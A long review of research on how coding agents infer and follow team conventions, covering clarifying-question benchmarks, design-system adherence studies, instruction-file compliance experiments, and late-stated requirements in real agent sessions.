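Asking before coding closed 62% of the performance gap between having no answers and having the full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Both models did much worse when they could keep asking while they coded, even though they had more opportunities to learn. The researchers suggest that late answers conflicted with assumptions already built into the code, and that the agents lost track of which assumptions still held. If that is right, an agent should settle what a prefix means before using it in function names.

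The agents also stopped asking too soon. They could ask any number of questions, but in typical conversations the client had fully disclosed only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent stopped. The agents may have been able to recover some of the rest from the files, but they did much better when given the full requirements, which suggests that they had missed a lot that mattered.

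Across the nine models in the main test, the agent explained a requirement correctly but wrote code that failed the tests for it in 6.1% to 7.8% of cases. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that the program should reject malformed historical data but accept an empty history. However, its code first converted the input to a list, which turned one kind of malformed input into a valid empty history, so the program accepted it.

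In ReqClarifyBench, useless questions lower a model's share of effective questions, but the document scores don't depend on how many questions it asks. Neither do the two main scores in *SWE-Clar*. An agent could ask about every minor detail without lowering its document scores or its main *SWE-Clar* scores, although a real colleague would soon lose patience. The results therefore show that answers are valuable, but not whether agents can tell which questions are worth the interruption.

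### Testing conventions directly

Conventions are a small part of all these benchmarks. ReqClarifyBench has agents build new software from a short request, so they have no earlier code to learn a team's habits from. Some tasks in *SWE-Clar* include a starter project, but the tests check only how the finished software behaves, and agents may organise its internals as they like. *SWE-Clar* also excludes design-oriented jobs that were hard to evaluate objectively, which probably removed many tasks where the choice of icon or colour would have mattered.

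*π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, comes closer in one respect, because its hidden requirements include output conventions and things the assistant should remember from earlier sessions. It also scores completing the task separately from working out what the user wanted before being told. If a user has to correct an agent's file names, the agent can still get full marks for the finished work but loses marks for needing the correction, which the final results alone would not show.

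A direct test of the `fetch_` convention could use pairs of repositories that differ only in the prefix of their network functions, with `fetch_` in one and `get_` in the other. An agent that always used the same prefix would be right exactly half the time, while an agent that followed the local code would be right nearly every time. Remembering which prefix is more common in public projects would not help. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small task-management program, reversing the existing examples to see whether the agents' choices changed.

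A third version of each repository could have no network functions. Any prefix would then be a guess, and the agent should ask if a wrong name would cause more trouble than asking. Comparing the three versions would show whether the agent asks only when the code doesn't show which prefix to use. An agent that asked equally often in all three would score well on a benchmark that counts only missed questions, but it would waste its colleagues' time.

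Prefixes are easy to score because a program can check how a function's name begins. Icons and colours are harder because the checker would need a record of which component or named colour the product normally uses for an action. A team that has documented these choices in a design system already has most of that record.

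## Measurements of adherence to design systems

When a design system records a team's choices, researchers can compare finished screens with it. They first did this with screens that people had built, and more recently with code written by language models. Most measured appearance, which is easiest to measure but leaves out much of what a design system covers.

### Studies of people's work

In *Understanding and Supporting the Design Systems Practice*, Lamine and Cheng (2022) studied the problems that design systems cause for the people who run them. They randomly sampled 5,000 issues (reports and requests that anyone can post) from the public pages of 41 open-source design systems, discarded 286 that they couldn't understand, and sorted the other 4,714 by subject. Component behaviour, such as how a button responds when the pointer passes over it, accounted for 42.7%, visual design for 10.2%,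 and documentation for 7%.

Lamine and Cheng suggest that companies seldom change colours and typefaces because they tie them to their brand. The choice of source probably matters too. Developers report a broken button to the people who made it, but if a product uses a working button for the wrong action, the complaint would go to that product's team. These issues are therefore weak evidence of how often people misuse components.

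The researchers also interviewed nine leaders of design system projects. One said that a user who presses a blue button starts to form "a mental model of what blue buttons do", which is the beginning of a convention. Six of the nine found it hard to balance standard components against the needs of particular products. Many recommended a bottom-up approach, in which the design system team notices a useful component in one product, makes a general version and passes it on to the others. In companies that work this way, a convention can exist in a product well before anyone documents it.

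Developers also depart from complete designs they are given. *Automated Reporting of GUI Design Violations for Mobile Apps* (Moran, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared 71 designers' mock-ups from more than twelve Huawei apps with the screens developers built from them, and found 82 violations. About 40% concerned layout, usually a component in the wrong place. About 36% were missing or extra components and wrong images or colours, and the remaining 24% concerned text. Huawei's designers chose the pairs of mock-ups and screens because they contained typical violations, so the figures don't measure how often developers make mistakes.

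The mock-ups showed the intended result, so these developers mostly failed to carry out a requirement rather than to infer one. Software can catch many such failures. The researchers' checker, GVT, matches each component in the mock-up to the nearest one of similar size in the running app, then compares their position, size, text and colours. In a test with 200 artificial violations, it found 96% of them, and 98% of its reports were correct. GVT would report a bin that a developer drew where the mock-up had a box, but it wouldn't report the bin if the designer had put it in the mock-up by mistake.

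In *A Computational Method for Evaluating UI Patterns*, Doosti, Dong and colleagues (2018) looked for a link between the use of a design system and an app's success. They searched screens from more than 9,000 Android apps for six components of Material Design, Google's design system. One was the floating action button, a round button that hovers over the rest of the screen. They then sorted the apps by average user rating, divided them into 100 groups and calculated the share of each group that used Material Design. The correlation between this share and the group's rating was 0.99.

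This doesn't show that Material Design raises ratings, because the developers chose for themselves whether to use it. A team with more money or skill may be more likely both to adopt Google's components and to fix crashes, and the ratings could reflect the fixes. The figure of 0.99 also describes groups of about 90 apps, and averaging over a group hides most of the differences between individual apps. For example, the floating action button appeared in 13.4% of the apps in the higher-rated half and 6.6% of those in the lower-rated half, a correlation of only about 0.11 between having the button and being in the higher half.

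The study is also a weak test of adherence. It counted an app as using Material Design if the app had any one of the six components, even if the app used that component for the wrong purpose. Some of the examples weren't independent, because six recipe apps with a fork on their floating button all came from one developer. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

### TaoD2C-Bench

A model that turns a picture of a screen into code can make a convincing copy without using any of the company's components. *TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the code as well as the picture. It draws on 2,861 production designs from 17 commercial platforms within a large online shopping business. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group.

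A design file is a stack of layers, such as rectangles and pieces of text, and its layer names are only a rough guide to which layers make up a dropdown menu. Two senior engineers supplied the missing information by hand, and a third expert reviewed their work. Over 18 months they produced 97,652 annotations of four kinds:

- **Component:** which component from the company's library to use, and with what properties, such as the size of a button or whether a switch is on;
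- **Group:** which elements belong in the same container;
- **Alignment:** how a container spaces out its contents;
- **Position:** which elements sit outside the normal flow of the page, such as a filter that overlaps other content.

The engineers marked each annotation as required or optional. For example, a developer can push two items to opposite ends of a row by setting the container to spread them out (`justify-content: space-between`) or by giving the second item an automatic left margin (`margin-left: auto`). If the design permits both, a model isn't penalized for choosing either. In the 421 designs that Shi and colleagues used for testing, 33% of the positioning annotations were optional, compared with fewer than 1% of the component annotations.

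An optional choice isn't a convention, because nobody expects a particular option. If a team always used `space-between` and its reviewers insisted on it, that would be a convention, and a benchmark that accepted either method wouldn't measure adherence to it. Many of the required annotations aren't conventions either. For example, an element that has to overlap another needs suitable positioning regardless of the team's habits. Component types and properties are the closest to what a design system requires.

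Eight models attempted three tasks with every design. In the main task, a model wrote the code from the picture, the layers and the library's documentation. In the inference test, it received the same material but only listed the requirements. In the realisation test, it also received the engineers' required annotations, so it could write the code without having to infer them.

The scores for code are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's choices that match an annotation) and recall (the share of required annotations that the model satisfies):

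F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a design requires ten components and the model produces eight, of which six match, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is 67%. Matching an optional annotation counts towards precision, but omitting one does not lower the score.

### How much of the failure comes from inference

These are the averages across the eight models. The last column divides the gain from the engineers' annotations by the gap between the original score and 100:

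| | Design only | With expert requirements | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component type | 57.37 | 75.71 | 18.34 | 43% |
| Properties | 37.19 | 61.43 | 24.24 | 39% |
| Grouping | 53.04 | 59.86 | 6.82 | 15% |
| Alignment | 23.30 | 41.13 | 17.83 | 23% |
| Positioning | 32.22 | 53.83 | 21.61 | 32% |
| Visual score | 80.19 | 80.37 | 0.18 | 1% |

If the annotations only removed the need for inference, inference would account for about 43% of the failure on component types and 23% on alignment. The rest of the failure persisted even when the models were given the requirements. The improvement varied considerably between models. On component type, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 62.47 to 81.72, closing 51% of its gap to 100, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 57.74 to 85.80, closing 66%.

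The annotations probably helped the model in ways beyond removing the need for inference. They also showed which layers belonged together, which may have made the code easier to write. If so, the percentages overstate the effect of inference.

Under the scoring rule, a component counts as the right type only if its overlap with the area it should occupy is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. A button 40 pixels high that sits 8 pixels too low relative to the rest of the page scores nothing, even if the model chose the correct component. Some of the failures that remained after the model had the annotations may therefore be small placement errors.

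The same calculation gives very different results in other studies. A correct statement of the requirements closed about 3% of the gap for the agents that took over projects midway in *Take It From Here*, but 73% for GPT-5.6 Luna in *SWE-Clar*. The share of failure due to inference evidently depends on what the task leaves out and how hard the remaining work is, so the figure from TaoD2C-Bench doesn't apply to coding agents in general.

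In the direct test of inference, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked seventh of the eight models at inferring alignment (20.64) but first at implementing it once it had the annotations (57.82). GPT-5.6 Terra was the best at inferring alignment (37.11) but scored lower than Gemini at implementing it (47.22). A team using Gemini would therefore gain more from written layout rules than a team using GPT-5.6 Terra.

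All the models had the library's documentation but no existing screens from the same product. The benchmark therefore measures how well they apply a documented system to a new design, whereas an agent in a real repository could also look at how earlier screens solved the same problem. Some of the annotations are based on the engineers' own experience, so a model may have lost points for a choice that another experienced engineer would have accepted.

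### Why looking right is a poor proxy

The average visual score of 80.19 and the score of 57.37 for component type are on unrelated scales, so the difference between them means little. The change between tasks is more informative. With the engineers' annotations, every model improved on every measure of its code, but the average visual score rose by only 0.18, so anyone who judged the models by appearance would have concluded that the annotations made no difference.

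The visual score combines the similarity of the two images (50%), the presence of all the elements (30%) and their layout (20%). It assesses one page at one width, before any user interaction. If a model puts a fixed gap between two items where the design calls for spreading them out, the page matches the picture at the designer's width, but the spacing is wrong on a wider screen. If it builds a dropdown menu from plain boxes, the fault appears when somebody clicks. Under the distinction Gao drew in the Affora study, the score measures only the painted layer, not the declared one.

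Appearance scores can rank results in the wrong order. On screens for businesses, which contain many forms and tables, the models averaged 62.79 for component type and 77.69 for appearance. On screens for shoppers they averaged 48.65 and 81.60, so the screens that looked closer to the design had worse component choices. The appearance score is still of some use, since Qwen3-VL-235B had by far the worst code and by far the worst appearance. But among the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored nearly the same on component type (60.19 and 59.89) and differed by more than six points on appearance.

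For models that work from a design system, *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) proposes measuring how often the code reuses existing components and how many of the system's rules it breaks. Both measures require someone to have written the rules down.

### Atlassian's comparison of written guidance

Many teams now write their design rules in a file called DESIGN.md. Google developed the format for its design tool Stitch and released it for general use in April 2026. The top of the file lists machine-readable design tokens, and the rest explains in prose how to apply them.

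The software company Atlassian compared such a file in 2026 with two ways of giving agents its guidance in smaller pieces. One was a server that the agent could query about a single component (an "MCP server", after the protocol it uses). The other was a "skill", a set of smaller instruction files. The task was a simple one, such as building a log-in screen in Atlassian's existing codebase. The tokens in this table are units of text, not design tokens:

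| Guidance | Share of the design system available | Tokens used | Time | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 5% | 4.20 million | 6 min 19 s | 43 |
| Server | about 80% | 3.75 million | 5 min 1 s | 35.1 |
| Skill | about 80% | 4.43 million | 5 min 23 s | 36 |
| DESIGN.md | about 30% | 7.21 million | 6 min 46 s | 45.3 |

The agent with DESIGN.md used about 92% more tokens than the agent with the server and 72% more than the agent with no guidance. Its token use also varied about 2.7 times as much between runs.

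Atlassian attributes part of the extra token use to the agent loading the whole file, about 19,800 tokens, every time. If the agent processed the full file again on each of its 45 turns, that would add about 900,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of the difference in token use between the file and the server. Much of the rest may come from what the file left out. To keep it short, Atlassian had removed much of the advice on when and how to use more than 50 components, and agents with the file generally read the components' code to find that advice.

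They were also more likely to rebuild components that already existed. DESIGN.md describes a button by its background, border and text colour, which is what a developer would need to make a new one. An agent in Atlassian's codebase should instead import the existing `Button` and choose an appearance for it. A rebuilt button may look identical, so a visual score would miss the problem, but the copy will not update when Atlassian changes the shared component.

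Atlassian warns that its results "should not be seen as conclusive" and that other models, prompts and design systems would give different ones. It also built the two methods that did better, the server and the skill. These gave the agent access to about 80% of the design system, while the file gave it only 30%, so the file may have done badly because it contained less rather than because it was a single file. The table doesn't show how well the finished screens followed the design system, so it is mainly evidence about cost.

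The file worked better when Atlassian used it with a design tool to build dashboards from scratch for a demonstration at a company event. The results had recognisably Atlassian colours, spacing and type. There was no existing codebase, so the agent had no components to duplicate. Studies of AGENTS.md files raise the same question about written instructions in general: whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

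### Style values and rules of use

Software can quite easily check a design system's style values, such as the exact red that "danger" stands for. *Figma2Code* (2026), another benchmark for turning designs into code, measures the proportion of style settings in which a model wrote an arbitrary value, such as `bg-[#ff0]` for a yellow background, when it could have used a standard one. A checker can calculate this from the code alone.

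Rules of use, such as "use the danger style only for actions that destroy data", are harder to check, because checking them requires knowing what the control is for. Suppose an agent gives the archive button in the customer-records product the "danger" style. The colour comes from the design system, the contrast is sufficient and the button is the shared component, so it passes every check on values. The button still breaks the rule, since archiving destroys no data, and users may avoid it.

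Teams seem to write down style values more readily than rules. For *DesignSpecs*, Wei and Maalej (2026) collected 17,240 different DESIGN.md files from public repositories. Of these, 99.5% defined colours and 45.3% defined styles for particular components. Only 43.7% had a section of "Do's and Don'ts", although some of the others may have put such advice under another heading. The figure for colours is high partly because Wei and Maalej kept only files with at least one style value that Google's checker recognised.

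That checker flags text that is too faint against its background, and it did so for 43.2% of the files that defined components. It checks the values in the file, not finished screens, and it can't tell whether a product uses its danger style for the right actions.

A linter can check some rules of use if the team records the condition in the code. For example, if the archive and delete buttons both call `remove(item, permanent)`, a linter could flag any button that sets `permanent` to true without the bin icon, or to false with it. Atlassian pairs its guidance with similar linter rules for coding standards, which run without using model tokens. A linter can't check a rule such as "make the most important action on the screen the most prominent", because nothing in the code records which action is most important.

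### Repairing violations with DesignRepair

A language model can attempt the rules that a linter can't express. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DesignRepair*, converted the guidelines of Material Design 3 into a database and built a system that repairs web pages to match. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists the components in the page's code, and a browser tool opens the page and records properties such as colour and spacing.
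2. The system looks up the guidelines for each component and property.
3. GPT-4 compares the code with those guidelines and proposes a repair for each violation.
4. GPT-4 combines the repairs into a new version of the page and resolves any conflicts between them.

The database separates hard constraints, which Material Design phrases as "do" or "don't", from soft ones, which it only recommends. For example, it is a hard constraint that a button must not be narrower than its label, and a soft one that the most important action should use a filled button, the most eye-catching kind. This division doesn't quite match the one between values and rules of use, since "Don't clutter your UI with too many buttons" is a hard constraint, but somebody has to judge how many are too many.

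Yuan and colleagues tested DesignRepair on 20 projects from V0, a tool that generates interfaces from a written prompt, and on 66 files from popular GitHub projects. It fixed 89.3% of the 196 violations they had found in the V0 projects and 85.2% of the 115 in the GitHub files. On the V0 projects, it fixed 92.3% of hard violations and 70.4% of soft ones, and the gap was similar on the GitHub files.

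Soft constraints may well be harder, since more of them require judgement. But the prompt also required GPT-4 to fix hard violations and let it treat soft guidelines as optional, which would produce a gap even if the two were equally difficult. The V0 projects also contained only 27 soft violations. The overall success rates are for GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

Repairing a page to match Material Design is also easier than following one company's conventions because Google publishes its guidelines with illustrated examples, and GPT-4's training data probably included many discussions of them. The model would have to get a rule that only one team follows entirely from the database, and somebody would first have to notice the rule and add it.

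### GUIDE and designers' judgement

In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubt that any list of rules could define conformity. They describe it as a designer's partly tacit judgement of whether a screen fits a product. An automatic rule that allowed only approved components would accept a screen that combined them in a way that clashed with the product's other screens, and would reject an unapproved component that fit the product well.

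GUIDE learns from what designers do. The designer describes a screen, and GUIDE generates eight versions in the design program Figma. The designer picks one and corrects it by hand. GUIDE then adds the corrected screen to its examples, rewrites its DESIGN.md file to account for the corrections, and adjusts a scoring model that estimates how well a new screen fits the product.

Twelve practitioners each used GUIDE to make four screens for each of two apps. They then compared screens from the original version against new ones from the version they had trained, without knowing which was which. The original already had example screens and an automatically written DESIGN.md file. Participants preferred the trained version in 61.5% of 239 comparisons. Eight preferred it overall, three were evenly split and one preferred the original. A few rounds of correction evidently taught the system something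 that the examples and the file had not, though the improvement was modest.

Lee and colleagues' scoring model, trained on screenshots from existing apps, recognised an app's style more reliably than it predicted designers' choices. Given some reference screens, it could tell a screen of the same app from a screen of another app 91.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 82.4% when the wrong answer was a language model's close reconstruction of the right one, and to 72.7% when the two options were versions of one screen with different amounts of another app's style mixed in. In the study with designers, it had to rank the version the designer picked above one the designer passed over. By the last round it did so 64.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

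This is partly because the designers judged more than style. Seven said they first checked whether a version contained what they had asked for, and some chose the version that would need the least correction. They also disagreed about what fitted. Two participants who started from the same two screens of a learning app trained GUIDE in different directions, one towards a lighter theme and the other towards a dark green header. Neither had designed the app, so both were inferring its conventions from those screens alone.

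GUIDE's scorer takes only screenshots as input. It could learn that the customer-records product uses thin grey icons, and would then give a thick red icon a low score. A thin grey bin icon on an archive button would probably pass, because the scorer has no information about what the button does.

### When a product moves away from its documentation

All these measurements need a reference, which can be out of date. *DesignEvo* (Yuan, Yang et al., 2026) distinguishes the design system a team has documented from the one its product implements. The two drift apart when a developer copies a colour code instead of using the named colour, or when an old pattern survives on a few pages after the team has retired it. Some of this drift is careless, but some is the start of a better convention that hasn't been documented yet.

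DesignEvo tries to recover the implemented design system from the product's pages and code. It opens the pages of successive versions, finds groups of elements that serve one function, such as a search form, and records which groups are new, changed, reused or removed. On ten open-source projects, it found the groups with an F1 score of 0.85 and classified 84% of the changes correctly, compared with 71% for the best alternative. The team still has to judge whether a change was an improvement.

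Suppose three screens of the customer-records product now show records on a new kind of card that isn't in the design system, with the archive button in one corner. A checker that relied on the documentation would count three violations. The leaders whom Lamine and Cheng interviewed might consider the card a good candidate for the design system. If a colleague then asked a coding agent for a fourth screen, the agent would have to choose between the old card in the documentation and the new one on the most recent screens.

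## Coding agents in real repositories and the effect of written instructions

Agents submit work to open-source projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers can discuss, revise, and then merge or reject. If an agent picked the wrong card for a screen, a maintainer could object before anyone used it. The discussions are public, so researchers can see how agents' work fares with people who know a project's conventions. Many projects now also put their conventions in instruction files, and several studies have tested whether agents follow these files and do better work as a result.

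### What happens to agents' pull requests

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's agent Claude Code in the two months after its release. They compared these with 567 that the same developers had made in the same projects, apparently without the agent:

| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
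| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Needed no revision (share of those merged) | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Added or changed tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Reorganised code without changing its behaviour | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Had more than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |

The last three rows come from samples of about 220 merged pull requests in each group.

About 23% of the revisions to the agent's work concerned code style, which includes names and indentation, and 48% were bug fixes. If these percentages are shares of the revised pull requests, roughly one merged pull request in ten needed a style change. Developers revised pull requests made without the agent nearly as often, and the amount of revision did not differ significantly between the groups.

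Maintainers seem to rarely reject an agent's work over a convention. Watanabe and colleagues attribute most rejections to the project's circumstances, such as an existing alternative solution or a pull request that was too large. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Ehsani and colleagues (2026) examined rejected pull requests by hand and found that, most often, reviewers had abandoned the pull request, it duplicated other work, or the build or tests failed. Larger changes were also less likely to be accepted. A badly named function is probably more likely to lead to a revision than a rejection, because it is easy to rename.

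These figures can't show how well agents follow conventions compared with people, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. The same developers gave Claude Code more testing and reorganising, which may be easier or harder to get accepted than other work. They also chose which of the agent's attempts to submit, and could correct its names first. If a developer who knew the project well fixed every wrong prefix before submitting, the agent would appear to have followed the convention. Maintainers may also have been stricter with pull requests labelled "Generated with Claude Code". The gap in acceptance could therefore overstate or understate the agent's own shortcomings. The data also date from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

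### Checking instructions against agents' commits

An agent that has a written rule doesn't need to infer it. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested whether agents follow such rules in practice. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories while those versions were in force. A language model extracted the instructions, and the researchers narrowed them down to those they could check:

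| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 |
| Explicit, with a concrete action for the agent | 8,726 |
| Also checkable from the files or commit details | 6,552 |
| Also had an acceptable checking program | 4,123 |
| Also had at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

The instruction "Run the linter before committing" fails at the third stage because the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran the linter. For each instruction that remained, a model wrote ten checking programs and ten pairs of invented commits. One commit in each pair followed the instruction and the other broke it. The researchers accepted a program if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another program largely agreed with it.

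On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions had a rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Small samples explain part of this split, since the median instruction had three relevant commits and about a quarter had only one, but chance cannot explain all of it. If agents followed each instruction at random 60% of the time, only about 9% of instructions with five relevant commits would show perfect or zero compliance (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% showed perfect or zero compliance.

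Faulty checking programs could produce the same split, because they tend to make the same mistake on every commit. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 accepted programs, 27 did not implement their instruction correctly. Many of these treated an example as a requirement, such as a filename that the instruction file used only as an illustration. Such a program would mark almost any commit as a violation. Other programs reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant, and the researchers could filter out only some of these cases. The programs also read whole files, so they could count an old violation against an agent that had edited the file. The split is probably real, but the exact shares are uncertain.

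Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than instructions about testing (63.6% compared with 49.2%). They followed instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, even less often (34.0%), but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. GitHub Copilot followed its instruction files more often than Claude Code did (66.0% compared with 52.2%), though the two agents' files contained different instructions.

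These results include few interface conventions. The model classed 21 of the 8,726 explicit and concrete instructions as about user interfaces, and the researchers could evaluate only three of them. Other categories may include some interface rules, and some teams may keep theirs in a DESIGN.md file. Still, the file that coding agents read may often lack a rule about when to use the box icon.

### A marker that agents never add by themselves

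An agent that follows a written rule might have done the same thing without it. Voria and colleagues could not rule this out, because they had no matching commits made without each instruction. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) avoided the problem by inventing a rule and using an instruction file to tell Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The marker is as arbitrary as `fetch_`, since any other word would have worked.

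McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction, that model added the marker to none of 524 functions. With the instruction at the top of a single 250-line file, it added the marker to 67.7% of 529 functions. McMillan then varied the structure of the instructions:

| What varied | Share of functions with the marker |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
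| Position of the rule: five places from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of instruction files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. There is fairly strong evidence that file length and contradictions didn't matter, but position and the number of files could still have effects of up to about six percentage points. The result for contradictions is surprising because the second file contained an instruction not to put any ordinary comments inside functions.

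Compliance depended much more on the task than on the structure. It was 84.4% when the agent built a button component and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, the only task that mainly involved changing old code. The old functions had no markers, so the agent may have copied their style instead of following the rule, but a comparison between individual tasks can't establish this.

The odds that the agent would add the marker also fell during a session, by 5.6% on average with each new function. At that rate, an agent that started with an 80% chance of adding the marker would have about a 69% chance ten functions later. The decline was uneven. In the analytics dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high. McMillan noticed the decline only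 after collecting the data, so other researchers need to test it again. If it holds, a reviewer who checks only the first few names in a large change could wrongly conclude that the agent had followed the prefix rule throughout.

Claude Opus 4.7 added the marker to about 82% of functions when it wrote code. It ran on a later version of Claude Code with different settings, so the improvement may not come from the model alone. In about a quarter of its trials, it asked a clarifying question and wrote no code.

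### Following instructions without solving more tasks

Agents can follow an instruction file and still solve no more problems than they would without it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, February 2026) tested this. Saravia (2026) describes the design in *Does AGENTS.md Actually Help Coding Agents?* Agents attempted problems from SWE-bench Lite, which come from popular projects, and 138 new ones from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had already written instruction files. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-written file, and, where one existed, with the developers' own file.

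Instruction files written by models lowered the agents' success rate slightly and raised the cost by more than 20%. Saravia puts the drop in success at 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new problems, while *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* puts it at 2–3%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by about 4% but also raised the cost.

The files influenced what the agents did. Agents used the Python package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which helps explain the cost.

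One reason for the lack of benefit is that the files often repeated what the agent could find elsewhere. All the model-written files that Saravia discusses included overviews of the codebase, but agents didn't reach the relevant code any sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the repositories' other documentation, model-written files improved success by 2.7% and did better than the developers' files.

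Agents may also fail for reasons that no instruction file can fix. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 17 tasks from three repositories, two of them for Codex only. The agents had no instructions, the full AGENTS.md file, or a set of reference pages to consult when needed. These are the shares of runs that passed the hidden tests:

| | No instructions | Full file | Reference pages |
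|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri examined the runs that nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not information about the repository. In one task, the program had to renew its login credentials before they expired, but the agent's code waited for a request to fail and then retried. Khatri considers this a poor design choice, but if the task description did not ask for early renewal, then early renewal was also an implicit requirement that AGENTS.md did not state. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because even a true difference of 30 percentage points had only a 57% chance of reaching statistical significance.

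The choice of outcome measure matters more for conventions because these success rates all depend on functional tests, which rarely detect whether an agent followed a naming rule. The rates therefore reflect the burden of reading the rule but not its benefit to the next developer. To find out whether written conventions help, researchers also need to measure compliance, as He and colleagues did when they found that RepoNorm's guides improved it.

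Some instructions reduce the total time an agent takes. One of Khatri's repositories warned that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt, down from 3.67, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This was an exploratory finding based on five tasks. *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* describes a larger experiment in which Lulla and colleagues repeated 124 real pull requests with and without an AGENTS.md file. The file reduced the median running time by 28.64% and the agent's output by 16.58%. These savings are hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found, but the experiments used different agents, tasks and files. A file's effect depends partly on its instructions, since a warning about slow tests can reduce the agent's work and a request for more tests can increase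 it.

### Requirements that users state late

An instruction file contains only what somebody thought to write down beforehand. *Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines requirements that users first stated after a coding agent had begun changing files. The researchers looked for these by replaying the agents' edits in 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The figures here come from *The 2× Rework Tax*, a summary of the study.

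Between 18% and 22% of the sessions that started from a clean state contained such a requirement. Of these late requirements, 54% arrived after the session's midpoint, which is close to what an even spread would produce. The researchers could identify the trigger for 730 of them:

| Trigger | Late requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preference | 599 | 82.1% |
| Something the agent had built | 117 | 16.0% |
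| An outside event | 14 | 1.9% |

Nearly half of the late requirements narrowed the acceptable solutions without adding a feature. Unstated conventions would often come up this way. For example, an agent might put a bin icon on the archive button, and a colleague would then mention that the product uses a box.

The summary interprets "preference" to mean that users could have stated the requirement at the start and chose not to. That may be too strong. The colleague may not have mentioned the box because they never considered that anyone would use a bin. Collins called this relational tacit knowledge, which people can state but often don't.

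In the five edits after a late requirement, agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code, compared with 29.4 after similar edits without a new requirement. About three-quarters of the lost lines had already survived at least three edits. The method sometimes counted reformatted or moved code as deleted. With stricter matching, the ratio between the two averages fell from 1.96 to 1.66, with a 95% confidence interval that just included no difference.

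A controlled experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives clearer evidence about timing. They gave agents 25 tasks, stating a constraint either at the start or only in a second round. In the second round, the agents changed 9.3 lines on average if the constraint was new and 0.1 if they already had it. The final code passed 92.9% of tests with the late constraint and 95.0% with the early one. One of the two agents changed fewer lines in total when the constraint came late, so stating a constraint early does not always reduce total editing.

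In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), annotators read 100 sessions from the same collection and judged that the agent could have inferred a substantial portion of the late requirements before the user stated them, using the state of the project, earlier results or errors that had already appeared. An agent can therefore infer some requirements even when they are a user's preferences. If every other archive button in the product has a box, the agent can find the colleague's preference by opening a screen with one of those buttons.

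Users also often revise their requirements when they return to a task. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 34 tasks that people had spread over several sessions. In 33 of the 40 later sessions, users substantially added to, changed or clarified the requirements. Agents in *SWE-Clar* had trouble using answers that arrived during coding, and the researchers suggested that agents update their requirements list, plan and checks whenever an answer changes an assumption. If the new requirement is a convention, someone should also add it to the instruction file, or the next agent may not follow it.

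### Which rules to write down and which to check automatically

A written rule is most useful when it specifies one concrete action and when to take it, as in "Begin the name of any function that calls the network with `fetch_`." An agent given "Use clear prefixes where appropriate" has to guess both the prefix and when to use it, which is why Voria and colleagues advise against qualifiers like "when appropriate." Written rules help most with unusual conventions, such as `// @tracked`, which no agent added without the instruction. They help less when they repeat a clear local pattern, because agents can often copy the pattern anyway.

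Written rules still leave borderline cases open, such as whether signing a user out is serious enough for the danger style. A few examples of how such cases were decided would help an agent more than a general statement.

Rules can also go out of date, though there is little systematic evidence about how often this happens. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instruction files like other configuration and gives two examples from its author's own systems. In one, the number of rules stated in the heading of a program for checking reviews did not match the number it contained. In the other, the introduction to a library of agent skills gave three different counts of the library's contents.

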